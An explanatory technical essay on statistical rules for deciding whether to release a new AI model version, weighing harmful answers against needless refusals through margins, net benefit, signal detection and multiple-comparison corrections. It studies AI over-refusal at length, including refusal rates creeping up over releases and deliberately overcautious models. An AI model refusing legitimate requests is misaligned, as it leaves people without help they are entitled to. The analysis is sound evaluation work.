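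*Through the looking glass* explains that the EMA has suggested adding a placebo group where possible, to show whether a trial can detect a real difference. This is often unethical when an effective treatment exists, but an AI developer can do a similar check by running the legitimate prompts through a deliberately overcautious model, such as the incumbent with an instruction to avoid all sensitive subjects. If the test doesn't show a clear rise in refusals for that model, passing it is little evidence that the candidate's refusal rate is acceptable.

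### Losses that accumulate over several releases

A margin limits the loss in one release, but each released candidate becomes the next incumbent. With a margin of 1.0 percentage point, five releases could raise the over-refusal rate from 3% to almost 8% without any of them exceeding the margin.

Better measurement doesn't prevent small increases in over-refusal from adding up across releases. Suppose the developer tests 10,000 legitimate prompts each time and every candidate has a true rise of 0.5 points. Each candidate has about a 96% chance of passing the refusal test, so all five pass about 81% of the time. The over-refusal rate then rises by 2.5 points to 5.5%, even though each release was correct under the rule.

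Medical researchers call this problem "biocreep". Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original.

One remedy is to keep a fixed point of comparison. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drug trials, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled results for the reference drug. Drug researchers have to rely on old data from different patients and conditions, but an AI developer can save an old checkpoint and run it on current prompts with the current grader.

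Suppose the developer also requires that refusals rise by less than 2.0 points in total compared with this reference model. If each release adds 0.5 points, the first three candidates would probably pass, but the fourth would reach the limit and have only a 5% chance of passing.

The total limit should supplement the limit for each release. With a total limit alone, a release that cut refusals by 2 points would let a later one raise them by almost 4. An old reference model also tends to differ from the candidate on more prompts than the incumbent does, which widens the interval. The reference can also go out of date if the developer changes its policy on which requests the model should answer. The developer may then have a good reason to choose a new reference, but it should recognise that the total limit will no longer count earlier losses. If it replaces the reference at every release,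 it will only be comparing each candidate with the incumbent.

This problem affects the harm rate less, because our rule requires that rate to fall with each release. A developer that releases models mainly for their new abilities may require only that the harm rate not rise by more than a margin, and increases within that margin can then add up over several releases in the same way.

### Gates that use the estimates alone

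Many release rules compare the measured rates with the limits and ignore sampling error. With a margin of 1.0, such a rule would release the candidate in our example, because the measured rise is 0.8. If the true rise were exactly 1.0, the rule would release the candidate about half the time instead of 5% of the time.

With small test sets, a single answer can decide the outcome. *Enmo Safety* (Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of instructions and filters around a language model, and an automated process that proposes improvements to that set. A gate accepts a proposal if the rate of unsafe answers doesn't rise, refusals of harmless prompts rise by no more than two percentage points, and at least one of the two rates improves. In one comparison, the old version gave one unsafe answer in 90 and the new version one in 89, because a platform error had lost one result. The gate treated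 the difference between 1.11% and 1.12% as a rise and rejected the proposal. The researchers then changed the gate to compare only prompts with results for both versions, and the proposal passed.

This fixed the missing result, but the gate was still sensitive to chance. It later rejected a redesign because unsafe answers from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rose from two to three. On a separate set of 290 prompts, GPT-5.3-Codex gave no unsafe answers with the rejected version and answered 1.9% of attack prompts unsafely with the accepted version. The two versions tied on Haiku. Khan and colleagues let the rejection stand because one further run was too little evidence to reverse it.

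They also note that a gate based on statistical significance would need much larger test sets than they could afford. Haiku had only two unsafe answers to fix in that comparison. Even if a new version had fixed both and caused no new ones, two differences would both favour it by chance 25% of the time. A rule based on bounds would therefore have returned "undecided" for every possible improvement. The estimate-only gate did reach decisions on this data, but partly by luck.

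A developer can also account for sampling error without demanding strong evidence. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. The gate calculates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than 3 points below the old one's. It blocks the new version if this probability is at least 80%, sends it to a person if the probability is at least 40% in the stricter of two settings, and otherwise promotes it.

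In simulations with test sets of 20 to 200 cases, a gate using estimates alone promoted 29% to 42% of versions that were truly 5 points worse, and the stricter AGO setting promoted 22% to 35%. The improvement is modest because even the stricter setting can promote a version with an almost 40% probability of being too much worse.

A stricter standard would block more good versions. With 200 cases, the table compares the results for AGO's stricter setting with what a one-sided 95% bound would do, calculated with the normal approximation:

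| True change in pass rate | AGO promotes | 95% bound promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 22% | about 1% |
| No change | 76% | about 22% |
| 5 points better | 99% | about 83% |

AGO sends its doubtful cases to a consultant, so the simulation doesn't show how many good versions people would eventually approve. The 95% bound is the better choice if holding a version back does little harm, but AGO's setting may be more sensible if an unnecessary delay does almost as much harm as a bad release.

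### Vetoes and missing results

Some failures are serious enough that a developer may want a single case to stop the release, whatever the rates are. AGO has a fixed list of such failures, including leaked personal data, leaked secrets and forbidden phrases. Any one of them blocks the new version, even if someone has configured that check only to observe.

Unlike a limit on a rate, a veto becomes stricter as the test grows. If a model fails in this way on one prompt in a thousand, it has an 82% chance of passing a test of 200 prompts and a 14% chance of passing a test of 2,000. A developer that wants to release the model therefore has a reason to test it less, unless the rule fixes the number of prompts. False alarms also become more likely to trigger the veto as the test grows. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand has an 86% chance of triggering it in a test of 2,000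 harmless answers, so a person should confirm each flagged case before it counts.

The developer should also check whether the incumbent fails in the same way. If it does, holding the candidate back leaves users with the failure the veto was meant to prevent. It may then be better to fix both models, or to block the dangerous answers with a separate safeguard.

A rule also has to specify how to handle missing results. A result can be missing because a model timed out or because a grader refused to grade a dangerous answer. In Anthropic's public challenge to break its Constitutional Classifiers, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Missing results may be most common among the most harmful answers, so dropping them can make a model look safer than it is.

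AGO never treats missing evidence as a pass. It labels a case with no results "not evaluable", a fourth outcome alongside promote, review and block, and one such case prevents automatic promotion. If the grader returns something that isn't a valid score, AGO marks the check as failed and sends the case to a person. Zeloni and colleagues explain that silently recording a zero would look the same as a measured catastrophic failure, and silently adjusting an invalid score could turn it into a pass.

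For a large test, sending the whole release to a person over one missing label may be excessive. The developer can instead check whether the missing labels could change the decision. Suppose some of the candidate's answers to harmful prompts have no label, and the incumbent's answers to the same prompts were harmless. In the worst case, all the unlabeled answers are harmful. If 30 labels are missing among the 1,860 prompts that the example lists as harmless for both models, the worst-case harm change is −0.5 instead of −2.0, and its upper bound rises to +0.36, so the candidate no longer passes. With up to 23 missing labels, the candidate would pass even in the worst case, and the developer could release it without getting those labels. With 24 or more, the developer would need to have people label some of the answers first.

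## Rules that weigh refusals against harm

Under a rule with separate limits, a large safety gain can't make up for a rise in refusals that slightly exceeds its limit. A developer that wants to allow such trade-offs has to measure both changes on one scale. Doctors face a similar problem with diagnostic tests. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, ask whether a clinic should adopt a new test that raises specificity by 10% but lowers sensitivity by 5%. Their answer depends on how much worse it is to miss a disease than to treat a healthy patient.

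### Net benefit

An exchange rate, in needless refusals per harmful response, provides that scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare such a rate to the one a wine importer uses. The importer pays in euros, sells in dollars, and can only work out the profit after converting one into the other. Here the income is harmful responses avoided and the expense is extra refusals. Counted in refusals, and per harmful request that users send, the profit is:

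net benefit = W × harm reduction − k × refusal increase

W is the exchange rate, and k is the number of sensitive but legitimate requests for each harmful one. With k = 50, one of the cases considered earlier, the net benefit in our example is 0.02W − 0.4. It is zero when W is 20, so a developer that considers a harmful response worse than 20 needless refusals should favour the candidate. When W is 40, the net benefit is 0.40, so in a million requests that include 1,000 harmful ones, releasing the candidate would be worth as much as removing 400 needless refusals.

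The two changes come from different prompts, so their errors are independent and the variances add:

SE = √((W × SE of harm change)² + (k × SE of refusal change)²)

At an exchange rate of 40, this gives √(0.178² + 0.166²), or 0.243. The last column of the table assumes a flat prior, meaning that the developer considered every value of the net benefit equally plausible before the test.

| Exchange rate | Net benefit | 95% interval | Chance that the candidate is better |
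|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.20 | −0.54 to 0.14 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.00 | −0.37 to 0.37 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.20 | −0.22 to 0.62 | 83% |
| 40 | 0.40 | −0.08 to 0.88 | 95% |
| 60 | 0.80 | 0.18 to 1.42 | 99% |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.67 to 2.53 | over 99.9% |

These chances account only for sampling error. If the true harm change were −1.0 points, as estimated from the human labels in the example on grader errors, the net benefit at an exchange rate of 40 would be zero.

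### Deciding on the estimate or on significance

Given the same data and an exchange rate of 40, a developer that minimises its expected loss would release the candidate, but one that releases only when the 95% interval excludes zero would keep the incumbent.

If the developer picks the worse model, its loss is the net benefit it gives up. If it releases the candidate, the candidate has a 5% chance of being worse, usually by a little, and the average loss over all possibilities is 0.005. If it keeps the incumbent, it has a 95% chance of giving up a benefit, and the average loss is 0.405. Under a flat prior, the sign of the estimated net benefit alone determines which choice has the lower average loss, however wide the interval.

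Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) defend this way of deciding in *Decision curve analysis*. They imagine a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. The first has reached the station on time on 70% of trips and the second on 67%, with a p-value of 0.6 for the difference. The statistician should still take the first bus, because they have to take one of the two. A release decision is similar, because users keep the incumbent model if no decision is made.

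Requiring statistical significance can also do harm. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical model for predicting prostate cancer that would spare nine in every 100 patients an unnecessary biopsy. In a study of 600 patients, the gain in net benefit has a p-value of 0.058. A study with a reasonable chance of reaching significance would need four or five times as many patients, and doctors would keep doing the unnecessary biopsies until it finished. Some health economists also object to requiring significance, and *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* calls rules of inference irrelevant to such choices.

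Another criticism of significance tests is that they control how often errors occur but don't account for how serious each one is. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) makes this criticism about medical trials and recommends minimax regret instead. Under this approach, the developer calculates each rule's average loss from wrong choices at every possible true net benefit, then picks the rule whose largest average loss is smallest. This requires no prior. The largest average loss is 0.04 if the developer releases whenever the estimate is positive, compared with 0.25 if it waits for significance. The 0.25 loss occurs when the true net benefit is about 0.40, because the developer would then keep the incumbent 62% of the time.

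The case for waiting assumes that releasing a worse model is a more serious mistake than failing to release a better one. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca* points out that replacing an accepted medical practice with something worse can have irreversible consequences, including harm to patients. Under a significance rule, the average loss from releasing a worse candidate stays below 0.001 whatever the true net benefit, compared with up to 0.04 under the rule that follows the estimate.

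Under a flat prior, the significance rule (release only if a two-sided 95% interval excludes zero) is justified only if the developer counts a loss from releasing about 200 times as heavily as an equal loss from holding. For a one-sided 95% bound, the factor is about 80, and our example sits almost exactly on that threshold. Such factors are hard to defend here. The candidate almost certainly gives fewer harmful answers, so the main risk is that its extra refusals outweigh the gain, and the developer can reverse those by bringing the incumbent back. Large factors would be easier to defend for a candidate that refused less and answered harmful requests more often, because the developer cannot take back a harmful answer.

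A developer can also combine the two views by using two thresholds. It releases the model above the higher one, holds it back below the lower one and collects more data in between. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes this approach for companies deciding whether to adopt a new technology.

### Priors and severe harms

A flat prior rarely reflects what a developer knows accurately. Suppose that earlier candidates of this kind had net benefits averaging zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Combining this prior with the test result lowers the estimate from 0.40 to 0.16 and the chance of a benefit from 95% to 85%. Under the expected-loss rule, the developer would still release the model, because a prior centred on zero shrinks the estimate without changing its sign.

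If more cautious candidates had usually turned out worse, with an average of −0.3 and the same spread, the combined estimate would be −0.02 and the rule would keep the incumbent. The decision switches to keeping the incumbent when the prior average falls below about −0.27. A developer should take its prior from a written record of past releases, because a prior made up for this decision could produce either answer.

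A high weight on severe harm can also reverse the decision. In the earlier split by severity, the candidate gave 28.2 fewer mild harmful responses per million requests, but added 0.3 severe ones and 400 refusals. If a mild response is as bad as 40 refusals, the candidate gains the equivalent of 727 refusals before we count the severe responses. The gain disappears if the developer considers a severe response as bad as about 2,400 refusals, or 60 mild responses. If a severe response is as bad as 4,000 refusals, the net benefit is about −470 refusals, but with a standard error of about 680, because the high weight multiplies the noisiest number in the test, a severe result that rests on ten prompts.

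Expected loss also treats a certain loss of 1 as equal to a 1% chance of losing 100. Averaging losses this way has been standard since Abraham Wald founded statistical decision theory. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, recommends Wald's approach for choosing treatments, which is to judge a rule by its mean outcome over repeated samples and discard it if another rule does at least as well in every situation and better in some. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) questions relying only on means. Its alternative starts from stochastic dominance, under which one rule is better than another if its chance of a loss above any given size is no higher, and for some size is lower. This ranking holds for any degree of aversion to large losses, but it often can't rank two rules because one produces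 more small losses and the other more large ones.

### Better discrimination or more caution

A model that gives fewer harmful answers and refuses more legitimate requests may simply have become more likely to refuse any request. Signal detection theory separates this tendency from the ability to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates the theory with someone who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to cycle to work or drive. This person can avoid more soakings by getting better at reading the sky or by driving whenever there is a cloud, but the second way means more needless drives.

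The theory treats a model as if it gave each request a suspicion score and refused every request above a cutoff. In the simplest version, the scores of harmful and legitimate requests form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the discriminability, d′ (pronounced "d prime"). The position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves is the criterion, c, and a lower criterion means more refusals of both kinds. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F is the share of legitimate ones, then:

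d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.5%) is 1.96. Our example records harmful answers instead of refusals, so we assume for now that every harmless response to a harmful request is a refusal. H is then 94% for the incumbent and 96% for the candidate.

| | Incumbent | Candidate | Change | 95% interval for the change |
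|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminability, d′ | 3.44 | 3.53 | +0.09 | −0.03 to +0.21 |
| Criterion, c | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.15 | −0.21 to −0.09 |

The candidate is clearly more cautious. It may also discriminate slightly better, but the test can't establish this. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a check that doesn't rely on bell curves. It compares the number of prompts that only one version refuses, separately for each kind of request. In our example, the candidate alone refuses 60 harmful prompts and 30 legitimate ones, while the other version alone refuses 20 and 14, which supports the finding that the candidate is more cautious.

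Counting every harmless response to a harmful prompt as a refusal can change the result for d′. Suppose that each model gave safe partial help on 200 of the 2,000 harmful prompts, and we count only true refusals. H becomes 84% and 86%, and d′ falls from 2.88 to 2.85 instead of rising, even though neither the harmful answers nor the refusals of legitimate requests have changed. Counted this way, safe alternatives lower a model's d′. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked models to predict their own refusals and found that the definition of a refusal can change how models rank. GPT-5.2 was more accurate than Llama 3.1 405B (88.9% against 80.0%) when partial refusals counted as refusals, and much less accurate (56.8% against 79.7%) when they didn't.

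### Retuning the incumbent

If the candidate offers only extra caution, the developer might get the same effect by telling the incumbent to be more careful. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of detail, and measured refusals of harmful and safe requests. The average criterion was 0.55 under prompts that told the model to answer and 0.30 under prompts that told it to refuse, and it was lower under the refusal prompts for every model. Discriminability (d′) depended mostly on the model. On a 0-to-1 scale of how much each factor explains d′, the choice of model scored 0.91 and the kind of prompt 0.08. Adding explicit conditions and a fallback for unclear cases made models refuse more but didn't reliably improve d′.

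The 0.25 gap between the two kinds of prompt is larger than the 0.15 gap between our candidate and the incumbent, so a system prompt could plausibly produce the same shift. The evidence is weaker for the strongest models, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested three of them, including GPT-6 Astra, on only 28 to 30 requests each. Their grader was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the final labels matched a human rater's on 69% of 105 responses. Most of the disagreements were over safe help.

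To find out how far to retune, the developer needs the best criterion for its exchange rate. At that point, a small move of the cutoff prevents exactly as much harm, in refusals, as it adds in needless refusals. With equal-width bell curves, the solution is:

best c = ln(k / W) / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. More legitimate traffic pushes the criterion up, towards answering, and a higher exchange rate pushes it down. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* uses the same balancing condition to judge how well animals adjust their choices to rewards. For the incumbent, with 50 legitimate requests for each harmful one, the formula gives:

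| Exchange rate | Best criterion | Harmful-response rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 28.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.47 | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| 40 | 0.06 | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 200 | −0.40 | 1.7% | 9.4% |

The top row shows the result of maximising plain accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally. Because legitimate requests are so much more common, the most accurate setting answers more than a quarter of harmful requests.

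At an exchange rate of 40, the incumbent is slightly too permissive and the candidate slightly too cautious. Moving the incumbent to its best criterion yields a net benefit of only 0.07, while the candidate yields 0.40 as it stands and 0.42 at its own best criterion. If the incumbent were made cautious enough to match the candidate's harmful-response rate of 4%, it would refuse 4.6% of legitimate requests, compared with 3.8% for the candidate.

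Nearly all of the candidate's advantage over a retuned incumbent therefore comes from its higher d′, which the test could not confirm. The advantage also depends on the two bell curves being equally wide, which can't be checked with only one pair of rates for each model. If the scores of legitimate requests were about 1.8 times as spread out as those of harmful ones, the incumbent could match both of the candidate's rates just by being more cautious. A developer can avoid these assumptions by running the incumbent with a stricter system prompt on the same 4,000 prompts and treating it as another candidate.

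Retuning can do more than move a cutoff. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves a model's weights unchanged and adds a checker that reads the model's internal state, compares its own classification of the request with the model's first response, and intervenes when the two conflict. Because the checker uses information the model didn't use when deciding whether to refuse, it could raise d′ as well as shift the criterion.

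### Where an exchange rate could come from

Few people could say offhand how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. In medicine, decision-curve analysis derives this kind of ratio from an easier question: how likely must a disease be before you would act? Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That is a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor must consider a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For a patient who would accept a biopsy only at a risk of 20% or more, the ratio is four.

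A developer can put the same question to experts by asking what fraction p of the people sending a request would have to mean harm before the model should refuse it. An answer of p implies an exchange rate of (1 − p) / p, so the break-even rate of 20 in our example corresponds to one person in 21. An answer at or below that fraction supports release, and a higher one supports keeping the incumbent. The experts should answer separately for different harms, since the acceptable fraction is presumably much lower for nerve agents than for lock-picking.

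Users know best how much a needless refusal bothers them. The developer can ask them, or measure how many give up or leave after one. But the victims of a harmful answer are often people who never used the product, so a rule based only on users' preferences would probably give too little weight to harm.

A developer can estimate the exchange rate from the financial cost of past incidents. Suppose one harmful response in 10,000 leads to an incident costing $2 million, and a needless refusal costs $5 in lost business. The average harmful response then costs $200, as much as 40 needless refusals. If the true frequency were one in 1,000, the rate would be 400 instead of 40, and a developer that has seen only a few incidents can't tell which frequency is right. A company's accounts also omit harm to others that it doesn't have to pay for.

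The developer's earlier choices are also evidence about the exchange rate. Under the formula for the best criterion, the incumbent's setting would be ideal at a rate of about 29 and the candidate's at about 48. If the developer tuned the incumbent deliberately and was content with it, 29 is a rough estimate of the developer's past preferences. The figure is not evidence of those preferences if the setting was an accident of training.

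None of these methods measures the exchange rate the way a test measures a refusal rate. Decision curves come from a formula of profit and loss that Charles Sanders Peirce published in 1884, and *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* concedes that in most applications nobody can measure either the profit or the loss. Doctors therefore compare tests over a range of thresholds, and Vickers and colleagues recommend the test with the highest net benefit across all reasonable preferences. If every exchange rate that the developer's experts and users propose is above 20, they can agree to release our candidate without agreeing on an exact rate.

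### Weights inside a composite score

A published safety score that combines harmful answers and refusals sets an exchange rate between them, even if nobody chose it. On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index based on five evaluations. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) calls the result a "refusal-weighted mean". It gives priority to refusals because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use.

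Suppose such a score is a weighted average, with weight w on the share of harmful requests refused and 1 − w on the share of harmless requests answered. In our example, the candidate refuses 2.0 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the incumbent and answers 0.8 points fewer of the harmless ones, so it scores higher whenever w is above 0.29. It therefore scores higher whenever refusing harmful requests has more weight than answering harmless ones.

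A weighted average of the harmful-response rate and the refusal rate implies a tradeoff between individual responses that depends on the mix of requests. If w is the weight on the harmful-response rate and users send k legitimate requests for each harmful one, a harmful response counts as much as k × w / (1 − w) refusals. With equal weights, that is 50 refusals on a service with 50 legitimate requests for each harmful one, and 500 on a service with 500. A developer that used one composite score for a school product and a general chatbot would be applying different values to each without having decided to.

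Other formulas make the exchange rate depend on the model. HiveTrace, which runs a leaderboard of safety filters, uses the harmonic mean of the share of safe content passed and the share of harmful content caught, which gives more weight to the lower share. For our two models, the shares are so close that the harmonic mean behaves much like equal weighting. For a filter that catches 50% of harmful content and passes 97% of safe content, catching one more percentage point of harmful content raises the score almost four times as much as passing one more point of safe content. Encouraging balance is sensible for a leaderboard, but the harm done by a harmful answer doesn't depend on how often the model avoids giving one.

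### Objections to a single scale

Some people reject any exchange rate between needless refusals and harmful answers. A needless refusal delays a nurse by a few minutes, while a harmful answer may help to kill someone, and they believe no number of lost minutes adds up to a death. Philosophers call goods like time and life incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure both.

Taken strictly, the objection means that no number of refusals could outweigh one harmful answer, so the best model would be one that refuses everything, which hardly anyone wants. A developer that releases anything more helpful has accepted some risk of harm in return for useful answers. Releasing our candidate implies an exchange rate of at least 20 refusals per harmful answer, and keeping the incumbent implies a rate of at most 20, even if the developer never states one.

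This reply shows that decisions have implied rates, but not that the rates are meaningful. Someone can reasonably choose between a career in medicine and one in music without believing that there is a ratio between them, and two developers may make the same release decision for unrelated reasons. A sum also hides who is affected, and 400 refusals of nurses are different from 400 spread over all users. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a precise figure such as 40 and use a wide range. The estimates favour release throughout a range of 25 to 100. If the range is 10 to 40, they favour release in only part of it, and the people responsible have to use their judgement.

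An average can also hide a catastrophic harm. A candidate could prevent thousands of rude jokes, help one person build a weapon, and still show a positive net benefit. The developer can give severe harms a much higher weight, but the result then depends heavily on a handful of prompts, as the severity example showed, and nobody has a sensible weight for the very worst harms.

A hard limit works better there. The developer releases the candidate only if its net benefit is positive and the upper bound on its severe harm change is below a margin, as in the rules with separate limits. In our example, the severe harm change is +1.5 points, with one-sided 95% bounds of about 0.2 and 2.8. A margin of 0.5 points lies between those bounds, so the result is undecided, and the positive net benefit on the other prompts doesn't change that. Some training methods have the same structure, such as Safe RLHF,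 which Chang and colleagues describe as training a model to be as helpful as possible subject to a constraint on safety. A hard limit again ignores the size of gains elsewhere, but the developer may intend that for severe harms.

The most practical objection is that a developer can choose the weights after seeing the results, just as it can with margins. In our example, the developer would release the candidate at an exchange rate of 25 and hold it back at 15, and both rates seem equally reasonable. Weights also change for good reasons. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised another of its scores, the Decision Index, cutting the weight of two component tests from 25% to 15% each and dropping a third because most models now did well on it. It published the changes, so readers can see that scores from the two versions aren't comparable, but a developer may change its internal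 weights without leaving such a record.

Fixing the weights in advance solves this, and a range is easier to fix than a single number. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, which covers a model that helps detect breast cancer, specified beforehand that it would interpret thresholds from 5% to 30%. A missed cancer counts as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral at 5%, and about 2.3 times as bad at 30%. The paper also plotted thresholds up to 95% for readers with other preferences.

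A developer can go further and publish the break-even rate, which in our example is 20, with the 95% interval of 4 to 46 calculated earlier. For readers who think a harmful response is worse than 46 refusals, the evidence clearly favours the candidate. For those who put the figure below 4, it clearly favours rejecting the candidate. The developer then has no weight to manipulate, although it could still choose a convenient figure for the mix of requests. It can remove that choice too by reporting the break-even rate as 0.4 × k and letting readers supply their own k.

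## Many harm categories and many candidate checkpoints

The release rules so far compare one candidate with one incumbent on overall harm and refusal. A developer usually also wants to know that the candidate is no worse in specific categories, such as weapons or self-harm, and often has several checkpoints it could release. Each extra category or checkpoint adds a comparison in which noise could change the decision.

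Checking only the overall rate can miss a large loss in one category. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) had a small language model repeatedly rewrite the system prompt it used for six kinds of task. Two of the rules they tried for accepting a rewrite were based only on average accuracy. In 13 of 30 runs under those rules, accuracy on at least one kind of task fell more than 20 percentage points below its starting level, even though the average had risen. In one run, the average rose from 39% to 61% while accuracy on simple geometry fell from 29% to 8%. Later edits repaired all of these losses, so a check of the final prompt would have missed them. Under rules that also compared accuracy on each kind of task with its starting level, or with its best level so far, none of 30 runs had such a loss.

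### Blocking a release when any category gets worse

Suppose the developer divides its 2,000 harmful prompts equally among 16 policy areas, the number Anthropic uses, and blocks the candidate if harmful answers rise significantly in any of them. If the candidate behaves exactly like the incumbent, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm, which would block the candidate, is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

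The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each category is tested at the 0.31% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are related. Holm's method sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 5%/16, the next with 5%/15 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee and can identify more regressions. If a single regression is enough to block release, the two methods always lead to the same decision, because Holm's first step is the Bonferroni test. Holm's method is useful when the developer wants a list of differences. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs among nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

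Both corrections reduce false alarms but make real regressions easier to miss. If the 80 harmful prompts on which our two models differ were spread evenly across the categories, each category would have five. Without a correction, the candidate would be blocked if it did worse on all five. With the correction, even doing worse on eight out of eight would not be enough to block it, because chance produces that result 0.39% of the time, which is above the corrected threshold. The candidate could therefore start giving harmful answers to eight of the 125 weapons prompts, a rise of 6.4 percentage points, and still pass.

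Correcting for multiple comparisons is the wrong precaution when a missed regression that reaches users would do more harm than a false alarm, which leads to another round of testing in one category. OpenAI's uncorrected tests for GPT-5.6 Sol made false alarms more likely but regressions easier to notice.

Even without the correction, a significance rule is easier to pass when the test is weak. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a candidate that was 2.2 points worse in one category, where the limit was 2.0, and 8 points better in all the others. With 512 examples per category, the rules released it this often:

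| Rule | 1 category | 8 categories | 32 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant harm, Bonferroni-corrected | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Every estimate within the limit | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Non-inferiority in every category | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Releasing this candidate would do little damage, because it exceeds the limit by only 0.2 points. But the first rule can also release models with large losses. If the true loss is 20 points, the limit is 5 and the standard error is 10, it releases the model 56% of the time even without a correction. The non-inferiority test releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

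### Requiring every category to pass

Requiring non-inferiority in every category needs no correction for multiple testing, for the same reason that the joint harm and refusal tests needed none. A bad candidate would have to pass the test in the category where it is bad. But good candidates rarely pass every test.

Suppose harmful answers may rise by at most 1 point in each category, the candidate is exactly as safe as the incumbent, and the models differ on 4% of prompts, as in our example. The developer needs about 2,500 prompts for an 80% chance of passing a single overall test. For an 80% chance of passing all 16 category tests, it needs about 5,900 prompts per category, or 95,000 in total. Most of the increase comes from having to measure each category as precisely as the overall test measured all of them together. The rest arises because each test must have a 98.6% chance of passing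 for all 16 to have an 80% chance.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Their rule allowed accuracy to fall by at most 3 points on any of the ten digits. In their second experiment, the proposed models raised average accuracy from 94.8% to about 95.5%, but the rule kept the incumbent in all five runs. They had only about 36 test images per digit. With so few images, their bound, which assumes the worst possible variance, subtracts about 41 points from each estimate. Even a sharper bound would not have been enough, because a model that makes no new errors on 36 images could still have a true new-error rate of 8%.

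### Pooling categories and protecting the gravest

With partial pooling, small categories borrow strength from one another. The method moves each category's estimate towards the average of all categories, and moves it further if the estimate is noisy:

pooled change = average + B × (category's change − average)

B = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true changes across categories, and SE is the category's standard error, about 1.78 points for 125 harmful prompts. If τ is 1.5 points, B is 0.42. With an average change of −2.0 points, a measured rise of 4.0 points in one category becomes an estimated rise of 0.5 points. Extreme results shrink the most, so pooling reduces false alarms without a stricter significance level. The developer can estimate τ from how much more the results vary than sampling error would explain, but with only 16 categories the estimate is rough.

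Pooling assumes that the developer has no advance reason to expect one category to behave differently from the rest, which is a poor assumption for the gravest harms. If training made the model safer on fraud and insults but worse at refusing weapons requests, pooling would treat the improvement elsewhere as evidence that the weapons result was due to chance. In the calculation above, the probability that harm in that category really rose is 99% without pooling and about 67% with it.

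A reasonable compromise is to give a few of the gravest categories their own limits and combine the others. With three separate categories and one test for the remaining 13, the developer needs about 17,000 prompts instead of 95,000, and three quarters of those 17,000 concern the gravest harms. A separate limit is of little use if the category has too few prompts. Zeloni and colleagues made a fifth of the cases in their simulations critical, so their smallest test, with 20 cases, had four critical ones. If a model passes all four, its true failure rate on critical cases could still be as high as 53%.

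### Picking the best of several checkpoints

Suppose training has produced ten equally good checkpoints, and the developer picks the one with the lowest measured harm. The lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. With a standard error of 0.445, the chosen checkpoint looks about 0.7 points better than it is, on average. If the true harm change were −1.3 for all ten, its measured change would average −2.0, the same as the candidate in our example.

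Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang studied it in models that rewrite their own instructions (*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, 2026). Candidates tested against the same incumbent on the same prompts share part of their error, and the shared part doesn't affect which one wins. In their experiments the unshared part made up roughly 44% to 60% of the variance, which would reduce the bias in our example to about 0.5 points. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, with a multiplier of 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen.

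If the checkpoints truly differ, the fraction of the winner's lead that is real is s² / (s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true changes and e is the standard deviation of the unshared error. When s and e are equal, half of the lead is real. In Hu and Tang's tests with 16 questions, the real share ranged from 1% to 51%.

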